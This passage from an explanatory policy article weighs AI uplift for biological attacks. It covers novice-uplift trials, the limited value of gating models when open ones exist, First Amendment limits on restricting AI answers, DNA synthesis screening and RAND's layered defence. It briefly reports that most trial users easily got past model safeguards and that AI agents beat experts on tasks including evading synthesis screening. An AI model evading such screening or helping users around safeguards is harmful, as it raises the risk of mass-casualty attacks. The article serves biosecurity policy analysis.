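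Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so if the novices had longer, the comparison favors the novices. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Of the participants with AI, 89.6 percent gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

AI did not improve scores on one set of tasks, in advanced virology. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for these tasks, and the group without AI scored slightly higher. An omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret, but it suggests that models help partly by finding the right document, and so help less when a person already has it.

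The two studies are compatible. Models seem to help a lot with questions that have written answers and much less with keeping cells alive. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. According to an analysis they cite, however, researchers exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The user would still have to be able to follow that guidance, and many of Hong's participants got stuck at that step.

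Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The newer evidence is indirect:

- *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 percent, and the others scored between 34.1 and 47.1. This measures planning by the model, not success by a person.
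- Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes from controlled trials that people with modest scientific backgrounds do significantly stronger work with the leading models.
- Reflection AI ran its own planning trial with 20 people, comparing Beam with another open model, Kimi K3. It reported no material uplift from Beam.

The comparison in the Beam trial warrants some caution, although it is reasonable to ask what a new model adds to those already available. If every developer compares its model with the latest open one, each can truthfully report no material uplift while the help available to everyone keeps improving.

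Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training could gain more, because they ask better questions and can spot a bad answer. But the United States already produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the skill have no wish to use it for an attack, though a single exception could do enormous harm.

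According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

How much a gate achieves depends on how much more the gated model helps than the best ungated one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success alone, 1.4 percent with the gated model, and 1.3 percent with an open model whose safeguards someone has removed. The gated model would add 0.4 percentage points, but the gate prevents only 0.1 points of that increase, or a quarter. If the open model were useless for this purpose, the gate would prevent the whole increase. The final step of the argument therefore goes too far, because a gate can restrain a dishonest user even when alternatives exist, as long as they are worse or harder to use. The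 gate's value shrinks as open models improve relative to the gated one, and RAND's finding suggests that many have nearly caught up.

### Why the law treats an answer differently from a vial

Congress can make it a crime to keep a vial of plague bacteria, which no court would regard as speech. But a written explanation of how to work with the bacteria is speech, so the First Amendment limits how the government can restrict it.

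The First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, so Anthropic can refuse to discuss virology with any user. A statute ordering it to refuse everyone who had not passed a federal check would raise a First Amendment question, because judges are suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content. The government normally has to show that such a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

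Courts are even more hostile to orders that stop publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge did temporarily bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, accepting that some technical information might be dangerous enough to suppress. But the order did not stop others from publishing similar information. The government then dropped the case, so the appeal court never ruled.

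The government can restrict speech more easily when the speaker knows that he is helping a criminal. A 1999 law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one, if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups. Both laws depend on who is receiving the help or why. A vetting law would be harder to defend because it would restrict the answers people can get even when the government knows nothing bad about them.

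Lawyers also disagree about whether a model's answers are protected speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that they generally are, because even though a model has no rights, the people who build it may be speaking through it and its users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that they are not, because nobody at the company decides to say any particular thing a model produces, so there is no speaker whose freedom the law could violate.

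Judges have barely begun to address whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to treat the output as speech at that early stage, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it.

Volokh and his colleagues seem to have the better argument about ordinary AI answers. If a student has a right to read a textbook on viruses, it would be odd for the student to lose that right because software wrote the explanation. Salib's view is more persuasive for an AI agent that designs a genome or runs laboratory equipment, because that is closer to action than to speech.

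For biology, the scope of a law may matter more than whether courts treat AI answers as speech. A narrow rule covering detailed laboratory help with potential pandemic agents would have a reasonable chance in court either way. A rule against discussing virology with unvetted people would probably fail if answers are speech. A government scheme for licensing AI users would probably also need protections similar to those the Supreme Court has required for film licensing since 1965, including prompt decisions and a quick route to a judge.

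No court appears to have settled whether the First Amendment protects publishing an open-weight model. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less well to a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that no person can read.

For ordinary science, the government has usually requested limits on publication rather than ordering them. In late 2011 its biosecurity advisers asked two journals to leave out details of experiments with bird flu, then changed their minds after the scientists revised their papers. Institutions still lack a systematic way to decide what to disclose, according to a RAND working paper on research findings that others could misuse.

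### Control where a design becomes DNA

Many biosecurity specialists argue that the government should worry less about information and control the step where someone uses it to make physical material. Somebody with the design of a virus but no sample has to get the DNA made, and most people order it from a company. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point for this reason.

A careful supplier checks both the order and the buyer. Software compares the requested genetic sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and a specialist reviews any match. The supplier also confirms who the customer is, that their institution exists, and that the order suits its work. If the results are unsatisfactory, the supplier can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

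The select agent model fits sales of genetic material much better than it fits a chatbot. Each sale has a physical product, a delivery address and a named buyer, and a microbiologist could show her federal approval. The select agent rules already cover some of this material. A company commits a crime if it knowingly ships genetic material capable of producing a listed virus to an unregistered customer. For other material, the obligation to screen is surprisingly weak.

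| | Legal position of DNA screening in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary under the 2023 guidance. The 2024 framework, which is still awaiting revision, would make federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen. |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from October 2024 recommends screening, and suppliers follow it voluntarily. |
| European Union | A Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would make screening compulsory, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament and member states. |

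Members of Congress have also introduced bills to make screening compulsory. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls for a federal standard because suppliers' practices vary widely. By one estimate, members of the industry's screening consortium have about 80 percent of the world market, so as many as one order in five may go unscreened. Existing checks can also fail. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got several suppliers to send them DNA fragments from which someone could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus.

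AI also makes screening harder. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a new sequence that has the same function but a different form. In one benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, AI agents outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading synthesis screening. Benchtop machines that make DNA add to the problem because their owners may not need to order it from a company.

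Some attacks also do not begin with an order for DNA. Bruce Ivins already had a flask of anthrax, and someone who takes a bacterium from soil or a patient does not need a supplier. DNA screening is most valuable against viruses that are hard to find in nature. For agents that are easy to find, the need for expertise is a larger part of the obstacle, so restricting expert help may matter more.

The two kinds of control could also support each other. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends better enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment, and checking audit logs before DNA is made. A supplier that could see how a customer had designed a sequence could judge the order on more than the sequence alone.

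### RAND's layered strategy

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026), published in August, combines these approaches. It addresses attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so the threshold is something like 70 million deaths. Its nine measures add detail to the four layers of defence that Guerra describes, from managed access to tracing attacks.

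Layers of protection are useful because each one sometimes fails. If model safeguards, DNA screening and early detection each independently stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would get past all three. The real share would probably be higher, because a person who can defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next. The same model could also weaken several layers at once. Guerra lists helping people get around biosecurity controls as one of three main dangers from AI, alongside making weapons easier to acquire and making new ones possible.

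Guerra told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, which leaves some time to build these defences. She says model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow down a sophisticated state, which has its own scientists and can run its own models. Against a state, the strategy relies more on detecting an attack early and working out who was responsible. It also uses public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain from releasing a disease that hospitals and vaccine makers can quickly contain.
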